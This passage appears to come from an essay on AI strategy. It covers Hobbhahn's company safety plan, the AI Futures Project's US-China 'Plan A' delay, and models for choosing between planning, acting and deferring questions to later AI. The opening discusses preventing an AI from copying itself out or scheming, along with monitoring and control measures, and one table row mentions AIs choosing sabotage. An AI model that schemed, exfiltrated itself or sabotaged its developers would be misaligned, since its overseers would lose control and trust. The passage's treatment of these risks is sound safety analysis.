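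Hobbhahn set two minimum aims. The company must protect its model well enough that neither a spy nor the model itself can get a copy out, and the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be scheming successfully. He then sorted measures into two layers. He expects catastrophe without the first, which includes keeping the AI's reasoning readable, even if that doubles the running cost for ordinary uses and raises it up to fivefold for risky ones. The first layer also includes monitoring that reasoning and the AI's actions, strong security, and *control*, which means designing safeguards on the assumption that the AI is already working against its developers. The second layer would also lower the risk substantially, but he gave it less priority.

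The plan is quite specific, but Hobbhahn reduced the harm a wrong assumption could do in two ways. First, many of his assumptions are pessimistic. He assumes no breakthrough in understanding AI systems and no large change in methods. If a breakthrough does come, the plan still works and the company is better off. Second, he wrote branches so he didn't have to predict whether the AI's reasoning would stay readable. If it does, monitoring that reasoning is the main defence and control is the reserve, and if it doesn't, control becomes the main defence.

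Hobbhahn is frank about the gaps in his plan. A company that refuses to pause for more than three months may also refuse to make sacrifices to keep its AI's reasoning readable, so two of his premises are in tension. The larger omission is most government action. He expects the American government to guard the leading project, but otherwise assumes no major treaty and no big new laws in the United States or Britain. That is prudent for someone advising a company, which can't legislate, but he therefore treats the three-month limit as fixed, even though governments are best able to extend it.

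### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, released in July 2026, sets out year by year the future that Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues would prefer. Governments carry out most of the course of action in it, which they call Plan A. In their launch post they describe it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, *superintelligence*, AI smarter than humans in every way, would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it until 2040.

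Scott Alexander describes the plan in full in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), although he contributed some of its text and so isn't an independent judge of it. Neither government trusts the other, so each has to be able to catch the other cheating. They begin with new chips. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few others, such as TSMC, Intel and SMIC, make them. The two governments order these firms to supply only licensed customers, and send inspectors to check. Next they trace the chips already in use through sales records and the heavy electricity use of large data centres. *Plan A* estimates that this would find 98.5% of them. The governments then move the chips into licensed data centres, where each side can audit what the other is running. The monitoring devices needed for these audits don't exist yet, and Alexander expects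 them to take one or two years to develop.

With that in place, the two countries raise the permitted level of AI at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans and use huge numbers of these AIs, inside sealed data centres, to work on making more powerful AI safe. They go further only when they are confident of the result. AI research is public throughout, so that outsiders can judge whether each step is safe. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, one of the plan's supplements, compares this with publishing only part of the research, keeping the algorithms secret, and banning large-scale AI research. Full publication allows the best-informed public debate but no secrecy about algorithms.

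In *Total research transparency would be nice*, published in Planned Obsolescence, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra calls Plan A essentially an arms control deal, an idea she considers old and simple. The AI Futures Project adds an attempt to work out how to implement it. The early steps are easier to describe in detail because they involve companies, factories and sales records that exist now. For the mid-2030s, the plan describes a dividend for every American citizen that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, and even Alexander calls this part of the story a "pleasant fantasy". The plan would be close to worthless if it were judged by the chance of every detail being right.

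Kokotajlo and his colleagues use the detail differently, to test a policy by spelling out how it would work in practice. Lawfare calls this "scenario scrutiny" in its introduction to an interview with him. A wrong guess about 2034 does little harm if writing it down helps them find a missing step in 2028. Alexander treats the plan as a minimum standard, so anyone with a rival proposal should be able to say where it would lead and whether that is better. He also cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change comes only in crises and is shaped by whoever has a plausible plan ready. On that view, a plan can go unused until a crisis, but someone must have written it beforehand.

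### What the critics dispute

Critics doubt the plan's assumption of political will more than any other. Semafor's *View* columnist wrote that the plan reads "a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed. Kokotajlo told him that the aim had been careful analysis rather than persuasion, and that he hoped more politically skilled people would build on it. A reader of the launch post objected that the plan assumes American leaders will, by 2028, see AI as a race to superintelligence that they can't separate from relations with China, whereas most politicians regard AI and China as unrelated subjects. The reader also asked why the government doesn't just take over the AI companies, since they are unpopular and a candidate could easily outdo rivals by promising a takeover.

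The AI 2040 forecast gives Plan A only a 3 to 15% chance of happening, according to Timewell's business column *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026).

Other critics think the pact would control the wrong thing. One commenter on LessWrong, a forum that covers AI safety, argued that limits on giant data centres won't help if researchers publish an algorithm that runs on modest hardware, and proposed restricting the spread of the ideas themselves. Defenders answered that the plan does include serious efforts to slow algorithmic progress. Another commenter objected that if the two governments alone held a very efficient algorithm, either could run it in secret, and the pact would lose its basis. One of the plan's authors added that restricting speech would probably leave the public less able to judge whether an AI was safe. A contributor from Lightcone, an organisation whose staff worked on the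 project, preferred almost the reverse of Plan A, with heavy restrictions on chip supply and less effort to stop new algorithms, and guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years by itself. Another participant ranked that variant among the roughly five plans that can compete with the published one.

*Additional research for Plan A* reports that many members of the team had different intuitions about cheating through covert projects, and that the team remains substantially uncertain. This matters because the 1.5% of chips that inspectors fail to find limits how long the pact can safely last. The team calculates that a hidden programme using those chips would need somewhat more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. If it needed only five, the plan would need a different schedule.

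A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked what happens if AI progress is slower than expected. Some people think AI will be a powerful but ordinary technology, which would call for quite different preparations. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, concedes that if AI is on course only for some useful inventions in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything". A pact designed for 2030 would then hold back those inventions for little benefit. Any plan for early arrival has this weakness, but the pact's losses would be on the scale of the world economy.

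### Plans that move the deadline

The formula V × S(T) assumes that planners can't influence the arrival date, but influencing it is the whole purpose of Plan A. If the pact succeeds, it raises the curve S(t), making every slow project in the field more likely to finish in time. Someone who valued the pact using only the old curve would count the risk that it comes too late but leave out most of what it achieves.

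Suppose that without a pact S falls to 72% after two years, 40% after five and 15% after ten. Suppose also that the pact takes two years to set up and that, if AI hasn't arrived by then, there is a 10% chance that the governments agree. If they do, AI will not arrive before the end of the tenth year. The attempt then has a 7.2% chance of success, which is within the range Timewell reports for Plan A.

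| Other work that takes | In time, with no attempt at a pact | In time, with the attempt | Rise in expected value, if late work is worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 40% | 43.2% | 8% |
| 10 years | 15% | 20.7% | 38% |

So an attempt that fails more than nine times in ten still makes ten-year work over a third more valuable. It also benefits everyone's projects, including the training programmes and new institutions that a near deadline hurts most. Anyone who counts only the benefit to their own work will undervalue the attempt.

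The calculation can also overstate the pact's benefit. If a forecaster has already allowed for a slowdown in S(t), adding the slowdown's benefit counts it twice. Pacts can collapse too. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades before they expired in 2026. If a pact on AI broke down in year six, five-year projects would keep their gain, but ten-year projects would lose much of theirs. The proposal limits the delay because of this risk, and because better chips and algorithms will eventually let small, easily hidden computers train dangerous AI.

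Plan A delays some deadlines more than others. Superintelligence comes ten years later than it otherwise would, but AIs at the level of the best humans arrive in the mid-2030s and soon take over most office work. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, report that only 8% of Americans are in paid work by then in the scenario. The pact gives people working to prevent a takeover by superintelligence about another decade, but people preparing for mass unemployment gain much less time and should use a different curve.

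The pact is still subject to the old deadline, because it has to be in force before AI arrives. Inspectors would need new monitoring devices, which are one or two years away, and the scenario's halt to large-scale AI research, which lasts about six months, doesn't start until 2029. On the AI Futures Project's own November forecasts, AI that can do all white-collar work may well arrive before the halt, so a simpler plan is more likely to be ready in time.

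*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt all work that advances general AI, possibly for decades. The agreement would cap the computation used in any training run and track AI chips to enforce the cap. The AI Futures Project's own supplement points out that two countries that have banned large-scale research don't need to see each other's algorithms, because they can rely on declarations and physical inspection. A halt therefore rests on fewer technical assumptions than Plan A, but governments would have to give up far more, so its political assumption is probably less likely to hold than Plan A's.

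The value of the extra years also depends on what people do with them. Kokotajlo and his colleagues would use them for safety research done by AI. One critic on LessWrong would rather wait for humans with enhanced intelligence, but one of the group replied that raising the intelligence of most people is very unlikely even in 60 years. Alexander expects that waiting will eventually do more harm than good, because safety research will lower the danger from AI while the danger from everything AI might have prevented, such as pandemics and nuclear war, grows.

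In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a much shorter delay of an extra year or two. On the curve above, a guaranteed two-year delay would raise the chance that five-year work finishes in time from 40% to 60%. A call for a two-year delay would need only a 16% chance of success to help five-year work as much as the attempt at a ten-year pact, but about an 80% chance to help ten-year work as much.

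A short delay also preserves more of what makes an early arrival easy to plan for. Most of the companies leading today will probably still lead in two years, and a planner can name them. A pact that lasts until 2040 would push the decisive moment past 2035, when the world is already one that Ord could only guess at. The pact would hold a few things steady, such as who controls the chips, but most others could change. Those who proposed the schedule asked Alexander to stress that it is provisional, and that they would recommend going slower or faster in the 2030s if the risks then called for it.

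## When to plan first and when to act on a best guess

A group may know which companies and governments will matter when human-level AI arrives and still not know what to do about them. For example, a campaign for a pause might give safety researchers more time, or it might drive AI development into secret government laboratories. A group that can't tell which is more likely can act now on its best guess or study the question first. Studying first improves its chance of being right but makes it more likely to act too late.

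### The case for planning first

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for studying first in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He thought people understood the strategic situation so poorly that for many key parameters they were "radically uncertain even about their sign", meaning whether an increase would help or harm. For example, faster economic growth might make governments richer and readier to cooperate, or it might pay for more computing power and bring dangerous AI sooner. Someone who doesn't know which effect is larger doesn't know whether to promote growth or oppose it, and spending more money on either increases both the possible benefit and the possible harm. Finding out which effect is larger is then worth more than almost any amount of extra effort to change growth.

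According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading-group guide to the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called an idea a *crucial consideration* if it could greatly change people's views, for instance by showing that an intervention they favoured does harm. He wanted more people to look for such ideas, and a base of capable supporters and donors who could respond when somebody found one.

In 2019 Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson built a general argument on Bostrom's remark. They defined *strategy research* as high-level research on how best to achieve a high-level goal, such as minimising existential risk. Research on values settles the goal, and research on tactics works out how to carry out one part of a plan. One strategy question is how to divide money between the risks from AI and from engineered pandemics, and one tactics question is how to build trust between the American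 and Chinese governments over AI.

A field with *strategic clarity*, in their sense, would know who the relevant actors are, what it could do, what might follow, which sequences of actions are good and how to rank them. It would also know that it had missed no important consideration. They judged that people working on existential risk had only a basic understanding of each of these, a condition they called *strategic uncertainty*. (No field could ever confirm that it had missed nothing, so someone who resolved to plan until everything was clear would never stop.)

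People who skip strategy research still follow a strategy, but one they haven't examined. The essay's example is the rule "when something seems important, try to persuade influential people of that". An advocate who follows it may approach the wrong officials, or the right ones badly, and leave a government less willing to take the risk seriously. Some such mistakes are hard to reverse. Rozendal and colleagues considered research safer, because its advice is general and there are more chances to correct errors before anyone acts on them. They had an interest in this conclusion, since the essay also made the case for founding Convergence, the strategy research organisation they wrote it for.

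They recommended that a field move gradually from values to strategy, then to tactics and action, while keeping some people at every level throughout. In their model, the total value of research at each level follows an S-curve. Progress is slow at first because researchers are unsure of the goal and the questions are vague and tangled. Once someone has separated the questions, each good answer suggests several more, and progress speeds up. Eventually the big questions are either solved or look unsolvable, and the next hour of work does more good at the level below. In 2019 the three put existential risk at the stage where strategy research would add most. They gave no data for the curves, so this was a judgement.

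They also wrote that the more likely human-level AI is to arrive soon, the more likely it is that acting on the current best guess is better than systematically building a strategy from the top down. They still decided against acting on a best guess, because they were very unsure when AI would arrive and thought that hasty measures, such as raising the alarm without nuance, often do harm in the long term. They also expected slower strategies to be very valuable, even after discounting for the chance that they would come too late.

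### Does study improve the guess?

Planning first is worthwhile only if it makes people more likely to be right. Rozendal and colleagues pointed to past successes, above all the separate discoveries that AI and synthetic biology might be existential risks. One reader, Max, answered that this kind of research had probably found nearly all the crucial considerations it reliably could, though he thought many more existed. He invited Rozendal and colleagues to prove him wrong with valuable results in the next few years. Kristoffersson hoped to do so, but Max and Kristoffersson didn't agree on what would count as valuable.

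Max was more hopeful about strategy work that stayed close to practical questions and fresh data. He compared it to executives arguing over their company's plans, rather than to Newton working out his mechanics. Rozendal replied that companies have an advantage because they can see from their profits whether a strategy is working. People trying to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened have no such measure, so it is harder for them both to learn from acting and to know whether their planning has helped.

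When Rozendal and colleagues posted the essay on LessWrong, a reader asked why strategy research would be valuable if people can predict so little about most existential risks. They replied that strategy research was partly meant to improve prediction, which is a reason to try it but not evidence that it works. Other readers thought the research could do damage, since good public analysis might give dangerous people ideas and bad analysis might confuse everyone else. Rozendal thought this went too far and named published work that he considered good and safe.

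### A model of the choice

Suppose a group's best guess about what to do is right with probability q. Acting on it gains 1 if it is right and loses h if it is wrong, so on average it is worth q − (1 − q)h, provided it takes effect in time. The action needs L years to work, and the chance that the AI hasn't arrived by then is S(L). If the group plans for d years first, its chance of being right rises from q to q′, but the action takes effect only after d + L years. Planning first is better if

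[q′ − (1 − q′)h] × S(d + L) > [q − (1 − q)h] × S(L)

Suppose a year of planning raises the chance of being right from 60% to 80%, and the action takes two years to work. The survival probabilities are illustrative.

| Illustration | S(2) | S(3) | Loss if wrong (h) | Act now | Plan first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival probably distant | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.54 | **0.68** |
| Arrival probably near | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0 | **0.30** | 0.28 |
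| Arrival probably near | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.10 | **0.21** |

When human-level AI is probably far off, planning first is much better than acting on a best guess. When it is probably near, acting is slightly better if a wrong guess only wastes effort. But if a wrong guess does as much harm as a right one does good, planning is twice as good as acting with the same near timelines. On those timelines, the two are equally good when the harm from a wrong guess is about 15% of the benefit from a right one (h ≈ 0.15), and planning is better when the harm is greater.

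Dividing both sides by S(L) shows which part of a forecast matters. The ratio S(d + L)/S(L) is the probability that AI stays away for the extra d years, *given* that it hasn't arrived by year L. In the distant case the risk of arrival in the extra year is 0.05 out of 0.90, or about 6%. In the near case it is 0.15 out of 0.50, or 30%. With q at 60% and q′ at 80%, planning first is better as long as that risk stays below these limits:

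| Loss if the guess is wrong (h) | Planning wins if the risk of arrival in the extra year is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 43% |
| 1 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 100% |

At h = 1.5 the unplanned guess is worth nothing on average, so no timeline, however short, makes it better than planning.

As with slow and quick projects, the chance of arrival *before* year L hurts both options alike. If forecasters halve both survival probabilities in the distant case, to 0.45 and 0.425, planning is still ahead at h = 0, at 0.34 against 0.27, although AI will now probably arrive before either option works. Rozendal and colleagues' sentence about near AI therefore needs qualifying, because a higher chance of early arrival favours the best guess only if it raises the risk during the extra time that planning would take.

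Real forecasts can favor either planning first or acting at once. On Kokotajlo's curve from early 2026, the risk averages about 18% a year between the end of the first year and the end of the fourth. That is below 25%, so even someone with his short timelines should have preferred a year of planning that improved the guess this much. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts imply a higher risk. With a 50% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028, and leaving aside any deliberate slowdown, a year's delay to an action that takes only a couple of months carries a risk of nearly 50%. Planning is then better only if a wrong guess does at least about two-thirds as much harm as a right one does good.

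These results depend heavily on how much planning raises the chance of being right, which nobody has measured. With near timelines and h = 0, a year of planning is worthwhile only if it raises that chance from 60% to at least about 86%. With h = 1, the chance has to rise only to about 64%. So a sceptic like Max, who expects little from strategy research, can accept it where mistakes are very harmful and still reject it elsewhere.

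Bostrom's argument corresponds to an extreme case of the model. If people don't know whether an intervention will help or harm, q is about 50% and h is about 1, so acting is worth roughly zero whenever AI arrives. Any study that improves the odds is then better than acting immediately, if there is some chance of using the result in time. But his argument doesn't support planning first when people know the intervention will help and are unsure only how much.

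Overconfidence makes guesses look better than they are. Bostrom advised people to prefer projects that are good on a wide range of assumptions. A reader quoted in *Superintelligence 29*'s discussion objected that this sounded like an irrational dislike of uncertainty, and suggested a better justification was that people may overestimate the benefits of their actions and underestimate the harms. The model supports this. With h = 1, a group that believes its guess is 60% likely to be right expects to gain 0.2 if it is in time. On average, it gains nothing if the true probability is 50%, and does harm if it is 45%.

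The loss h can depend on the arrival date. People who raise a clumsy alarm might lose their credibility for ten years, but most of that harm disappears if AI arrives in two. For harms of this kind, an earlier arrival makes rash action less harmful and delay more dangerous. Other harms, such as provoking a race between the United States and China, would be at least as bad if AI came soon. The formula also assumes that a mistake does harm only if its effects come before AI does. If the harm is immediate, the formula undervalues planning. On the near timelines above, an immediate loss of just 0.1 is enough to make planning as good as acting.

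### How long to plan

Most groups could plan for less than a year. A shorter period may bring most of the benefit if the first few weeks uncover the worst mistakes, or almost none if researchers spend those weeks clarifying the questions, as they do at the bottom of Rozendal and colleagues' S-curve. The invented numbers below illustrate both possibilities, using the near timelines and a steady risk through the extra year. The values assume that AI hasn't arrived by year L.

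| Time spent planning | Fast start: chance right | Value if h = 0 | Value if h = 1 | Slow start: chance right | Value if h = 0 | Value if h = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | 60% | **0.60** | 0.20 |
| One month | 70% | 0.68 | 0.39 | 61% | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| Three months | 75% | **0.69** | **0.46** | 64% | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| One year | 80% | 0.56 | 0.42 | 80% | 0.56 | **0.42** |

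With a fast start, about three months of planning is best whether or not mistakes do harm, and even one month is much better than none. With a slow start, the choice is close to all or nothing, and the group should act at once if mistakes are harmless or spend the full year planning if they are not.

A fast start is more likely when a group only has to learn what other people have already worked out, as when a company chooses among known safety measures. A slow start is more likely when a group asks something nobody has worked on, such as how to share power between countries after human-level AI. Many more people have studied AI strategy since 2019, so more questions should now have been worked out already.

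Karnofsky's change of advice suggests that this has happened. In *Call to vigilance*, Karnofsky (2021) ended a series of essays on the importance of this century without a call to action, because it was unclear which actions would help and which would harm. He asked readers to do whatever seemed robustly good and otherwise to put themselves in a better position to act later. At the time, he gave transformative AI a little over a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060, so waiting seemed to do little harm.

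By October 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic and described the opposite situation. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he pointed to many concrete projects, technical and non-technical, that had clear goals and that people could start on. If he is right, many people now have a better first guess than they had in 2021, and more reason to act on it whatever they think about timelines. But a clear goal only lets people tell when they have finished a project, and finishing it may not reduce the danger. A manager at an AI company also isn't a neutral judge of whether safety work there reduces the danger.

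### Learning by acting, working in parallel, and rivals

In the model, only planning improves a guess, but people also learn by trying things. Rozendal and colleagues acknowledged that it is hard to tell how receptive officials are to existential risk without talking to them. But they thought strategic uncertainty reduced the net value of such contact, because uninformed action might backfire. Max objected that plenty of contact is safe, such as interviewing government staff or working in a ministry without recommending anything. Rozendal agreed and said they should have written "affecting" or "changing" instead of "interacting", since people can observe a system from the inside at little risk if they don't try to make big changes to it.

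The essay also concedes in a footnote that even risky action yields information, and it treats this as a reason for AI policy to concentrate on the near and medium term. According to the essay, such policies would probably yield less information, though still a good amount, at a much lower risk of long-term harm.

To see how much learning by acting could matter, suppose a group discovers after a year of work whether its choice was right. If it was wrong, the group switches to a second choice, which has an even chance of being right and takes another two years. Assume that planners get the same second chance once they begin to act, and that S(4) is 0.25 on the near timelines and 0.80 on the distant ones. With h = 0, if AI is probably near, acting now is worth 0.37 and planning first 0.31, a bigger advantage for acting than before. If AI is probably distant, planning first is still worth more,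 at 0.76 compared with 0.71, but its advantage is much smaller than before.

Learning that a guess was wrong doesn't help much if the damage is already done. The group may be unable to retract a published algorithm or repair a broken relationship with a government. If the group can stop in time, a mistaken guess wastes only the time spent on it, and h is effectively zero. Before starting, the group may therefore gain more from asking how soon a mistake would show and whether anyone could still undo it than from thinking for another month about whether the guess is right.

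A group can also plan and act at the same time. Suppose a tenth of the group plans for a year while the rest act on the best guess, and everyone switches if the planners find that it was wrong. Planning raises the chance of being right from 60% to 80%, so the planners catch half of the wrong guesses. With near timelines and h = 0, this arrangement is worth 0.34, compared with 0.30 if everyone acts and 0.28 if everyone plans first. With distant timelines, it is about as good as planning first (0.66 compared with 0.68). If h = 1, planning first is better even with near timelines (0.21 compared with 0.16), because those who act early on a wrong guess do harm before the planners report. A group can avoid part of this loss by acting early only on guesses that would do little harm if wrong.

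Rozendal and colleagues recommended something close to working in parallel, with some people on tactics and action even while strategy was the priority. This approach suits a whole field better than a single person, because a student can't spend a tenth of their time on planning for very long, but one organisation can study strategy while twenty others continue their work, provided the twenty are willing to change course in response to the findings.

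Finally, other people may act while a group is still planning. A government might pass a premature AI law that is hard to repeal, or a rival campaign might turn the public against an idea before anyone has explained it well. Rozendal and colleagues preferred to persuade such people to wait. If that failed, they thought it could be right to act to limit the damage, even if everyone would have been better off if nobody had acted early. They added that research which exaggerates the uncertainty can hold back careful people and leave careless people to take the lead.

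The risk that a rival may close off an option is another reason to act early. In the distant case with h = 0, planning first was ahead by 0.68 to 0.54. But if there is more than about a 21% chance that somebody will close off the option during the planning year, acting now is better, even though human-level AI is probably far away. For example, a vote on a bill next month can justify acting on a best guess when the AI forecast alone would not.

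### Is enough already known to act?

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which protests and lobbies for an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced AI. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025) argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk of catastrophe was too high and too close, and that it was time to work on solutions. She thinks a good intervention works across a wide range of arrival dates, and that plans affected by every small change in a forecast are probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

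She thought it could be well worth making one good timeline estimate, and she exempted *AI 2027* from her criticism because it did much more than predict a date. She objected to the constant revisions and to what people did in response. She had seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something quicker, which usually turned out to be worse. They forgot that the first project would have done some good every year before 2029, and that AI might well arrive after the median date.

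Commenting on Elmore's post, tlevin agreed that people plan too much around a median year. He thought planning around the whole distribution leads to more robust actions with higher expected value, but he strongly disagreed that people already knew enough. He wanted narrower estimates of when the most important decisions about transformative AI would be made, because other choices depend on the timing. In his examples, campaigners need a different political strategy if the present American administration will make those decisions, and public communication is worth more if the people in charge will still remember what they heard in 2025. The timing also affects whether someone should go to graduate school, how fast donors should spend, and whether safety research on today's models will apply to the ones that matter.

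In the model, both of them seem partly right. Suppose q is 60%, q′ is 80%, h is 0, and the risk of arrival during a year's planning is either 20% or 30%, with equal odds. Acting and planning are then equally good on average, and finding out which risk is correct adds only about 3% to the value of the better choice. Elmore has this kind of update in mind. If the risk is instead either 5% or 60%, finding out adds about 13%, but research that takes more than about four months cancels even that gain. Since forecasters still disagree by decades, a quick improvement in the forecast can be worth having, but it probably isn't worth adjusting plans every time a company releases an AI model.

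Benjamin Todd gave similar advice in the same discussion. He thought forecasts had fallen enough between 2022 and 2024 for many people to reassess their plans, but he advised against adjusting them from month to month. David Manheim, another commenter, observed that some policies don't depend on the date. If mass unemployment is coming, a government needs the same policies whether it has five years or seven.

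Kristoffersson, who co-wrote the 2019 essay, argued that the useful question is when each of several developments will happen and what kinds of AI will exist then, because the safety measures people need depend on the answer. Elmore replied that knowledge of these things is far too coarse to guide important decisions. She saw almost no chance of steering the technical direction of AI from here, and thought the only promising course was to slow development and establish democratic oversight. The 2022 nearcast gives her doubts some support, because it was out of date on a central technical point within three years. But distrust of detailed forecasts is a reason to choose actions that are good in many scenarios, and it does not show whether a pause campaign is one of them.

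Michael Dickens argued that no amount of forecasting will bring much confidence, and that an international treaty to slow AI down works in more possible futures than any other plan. A commenter called calebp disagreed, pointing out that a pause campaigner needs some idea of whether a frightening accident will come before society loses control, what to prepare for it, and how quickly to spend money and use people's energy. The campaign has to succeed before the AI arrives, even though a demand for a pause may suit AI at any level of ability, as Elmore claims.

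The sharpest disagreement was over whether acting early could do harm. Kristoffersson raised the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too soon might spoil the chance of winning one later, when AI is improving extremely fast and a pause would matter most. Elmore thought it was a mistake to save political influence for a perfect moment. She expected the campaign to gain influence with time, and thought an accident would build support for a pause only if people had already heard of the idea. Will Aldred supported her with research, cited by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, which found that American presidents tend to gain influence when they succeed in Congress rather than use it up.

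In the model's terms, Elmore puts h close to zero for early campaigning, and Shulman puts it well above zero. The presidential evidence concerns campaigns that win, so we can learn little from it about what happens to a campaign that asks too soon and fails. Amodei's call for a delay in September 2026 at least shows that earlier demands for a pause hadn't made the idea impossible to propose, though nobody has shown that those demands helped bring about his call.

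Another commenter, titotal, questioned whether a much more common activity, telling the public that AI will arrive soon, does more good than harm. An investor who believes the forecast but doesn't care about the danger may put more money into AI and bring it closer. People may also be less willing to listen to someone whose last bold prediction was wrong. Elmore had her own doubts about leading with timelines, because they cause panic and invite people to quibble over dates. The same forecast could therefore speed AI up or help slow it down, depending on who hears it. Finding out how investors, officials and voters respond to such forecasts would be modest, practical strategy research. It would take a few weeks, so it could be finished before even the shortest of the November timelines runs out.

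## Which decisions can be left to later, more capable AI

Many strategic questions about human-level AI would take years to answer, but people may be able to leave some of them until more capable AI can help. This is *deferral*, which its supporters often call "punting". If AI is likely to arrive sooner, so is its help, but that help is useful only if it comes before people have to make the decisions that depend on it.

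### The just-in-time view

*Which questions can't we punt?* (Vaintrob, Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar, 2026) argues that strategy researchers should concentrate on the early part of the transition to advanced AI, even if that means postponing questions that matter more in the end. There are more open questions than researchers have time for. At some point AI, together with the extra human attention it attracts, will greatly increase the world's capacity for this kind of research. The later work on the same questions may be so extensive that today's research turns out to be worth orders of magnitude less than it seemed. Today's research keeps its value if it informs a decision that people have to make before that increase, or if it helps AI contribute to the research sooner or better.

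The three researchers say the early period ends a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times today's. They guess that this is about five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15 years, and call this guess eyeballed. Counting from publication in February 2026, that means early 2031, with a range from mid-2027 to 2041. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts, in which a Superhuman AI Researcher probably arrives in 2027, support the early end of the range if skill at AI research carries over to strategy.

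The effect could be large if returns to work are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of the total work on a question adds the same value. The value of a little extra work is then inversely proportional to the total. If people and AI will eventually do 100 units of work on a question, an extra hour today adds about 1% of what it would add if the total stayed at one unit.

That 1% holds only if the later work comes in time for the decision. Even at a hundred times today's capacity, researchers need a year to do a hundred years' worth of today's research. Suppose people do one unit of work a year on a question for five years, and capacity then jumps a hundredfold:

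| Time from the jump to the decision | Work done with AI's help | Value of an extra hour today, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 units | 100% |
| Two weeks | 4 units | 57% |
| Two months | 17 units | 23% |
| One year | 100 units | 5% |

Today's researchers lose little by leaving the question for later if the decision comes a year after the jump in research capacity, but an hour of their work keeps more than half its value if the decision comes only two weeks after. These estimates are only a guide, because capacity would probably rise gradually and an AI's unit of work may be better or worse than a person's.

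### What to keep and what to postpone

Vaintrob and colleagues would postpone any question about the later stages of the transition unless someone can show why it can't wait. It isn't enough that the subject is important and that few people work on it. Within most subjects, though, they find something worth doing now:

| Subject | Postpone | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI, and what legal systems do now that people would still need |
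| AI safety | How governments could deploy or control superintelligence | Whether early systems are safe enough to trust with later problems |
| Coups | Coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Coups that could happen sooner, and coalitions against later ones |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division | Better concepts, and some scoping of what might happen |
| Deals with AI | Exactly which AIs would prefer a deal to sabotage | Whether AI that can make deals will arrive before people want to make them |
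| AI welfare | Exactly how companies should respond to an AI's reports about itself | When AI might come to matter morally, and which decisions about it would be hard to reverse |

The questions they most want answered are about the next few years: which effects of AI will come first, which early choices will be hard to undo, and which of a society's checks and balances will stop working once AI does much of the society's work. People have to predict which checks will fail and fix them before they do, because a government that has escaped its checks is unlikely to restore them.

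There is also a case for human researchers working now on some very basic questions, such as what sort of thing an AI system is and how to describe its reasoning. AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can devise good new ones. In that case, a better concept from a human researcher would improve a great deal of later AI work. One reader doubted that this was worth the effort, since work on concepts is the slowest to do and the hardest to evaluate.

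The further ahead a question lies, the broader it has to be to stay on their list, because we can't foresee distant periods well enough to give reliable detailed answers about them. They would ask what sort of world would be in a good position at the end of the early period. They are sceptical of working backwards from the distant future, because that requires reasoning across several eras that may have little in common with the present.

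Vaintrob and colleagues think the strategy for the early period is still unsettled, while some people think it only needs to be carried out. Karnofsky's dozens of concrete projects are compatible with their view, because a field can have many well-defined projects and still lack answers that a funder needs to choose between them, such as whether AI-assisted coups become a serious danger before superintelligence or only with it.

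They recommend a quick first look even at questions they would postpone, in case they have misjudged when the answers will be needed. A reader added that it is easier to hire someone for a job you can do well yourself. Someone who has worked on a question will likewise find it easier to hand it over to AI and judge whether the answer is good.

### How confident a planner has to be

In a reply to the post, Ord accepted the argument for questions that are certain to receive more than a hundred times as much work before anyone needs the answer. He doubted that people can often be certain. If p is the chance that the later work arrives in time and cuts the value of today's work to 1%, today's work keeps (1 − p) + 0.01p of its value:

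| Chance that later AI work arrives in time | Value that today's work keeps | How many times as good it must otherwise be to compete with work that can't wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 2 |
| 80% | 21% | 4.8 |
| 90% | 11% | 9.2 |
| 99% | 2% | 50 |

Even when there is a 50% chance that later AI will overtake their work, many people should carry on with late-stage questions, because it isn't rare for a person's best project of one kind to be more than twice as good as their best of another. Ord therefore treats the chance of later help as one factor in choosing a project, not as grounds for ruling it out. For a whole field with logarithmic returns, he calculates that a question with a 50% chance of being overtaken should get half as much work as an equally important one that can't wait. A question with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much, which is still considerably more than a brief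 first look.

Ord finds it hard to be more than 90% confident that most questions can be left to later AI. People outside the AI companies may not have access to the best tools, and they may need an answer earlier than expected because an idea takes time to win acceptance. AI may also become excellent at engineering well before it is any good at philosophy.

Cotton-Barratt agreed with the arithmetic but thought that more than 90% was often reasonable. He suggested that people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone went to the moon. They would have been right, with generations to spare. If AI compresses the same progress into a few years, the thinking may still come first, but perhaps only by a few months, and the table of delays above shows how much that margin matters.

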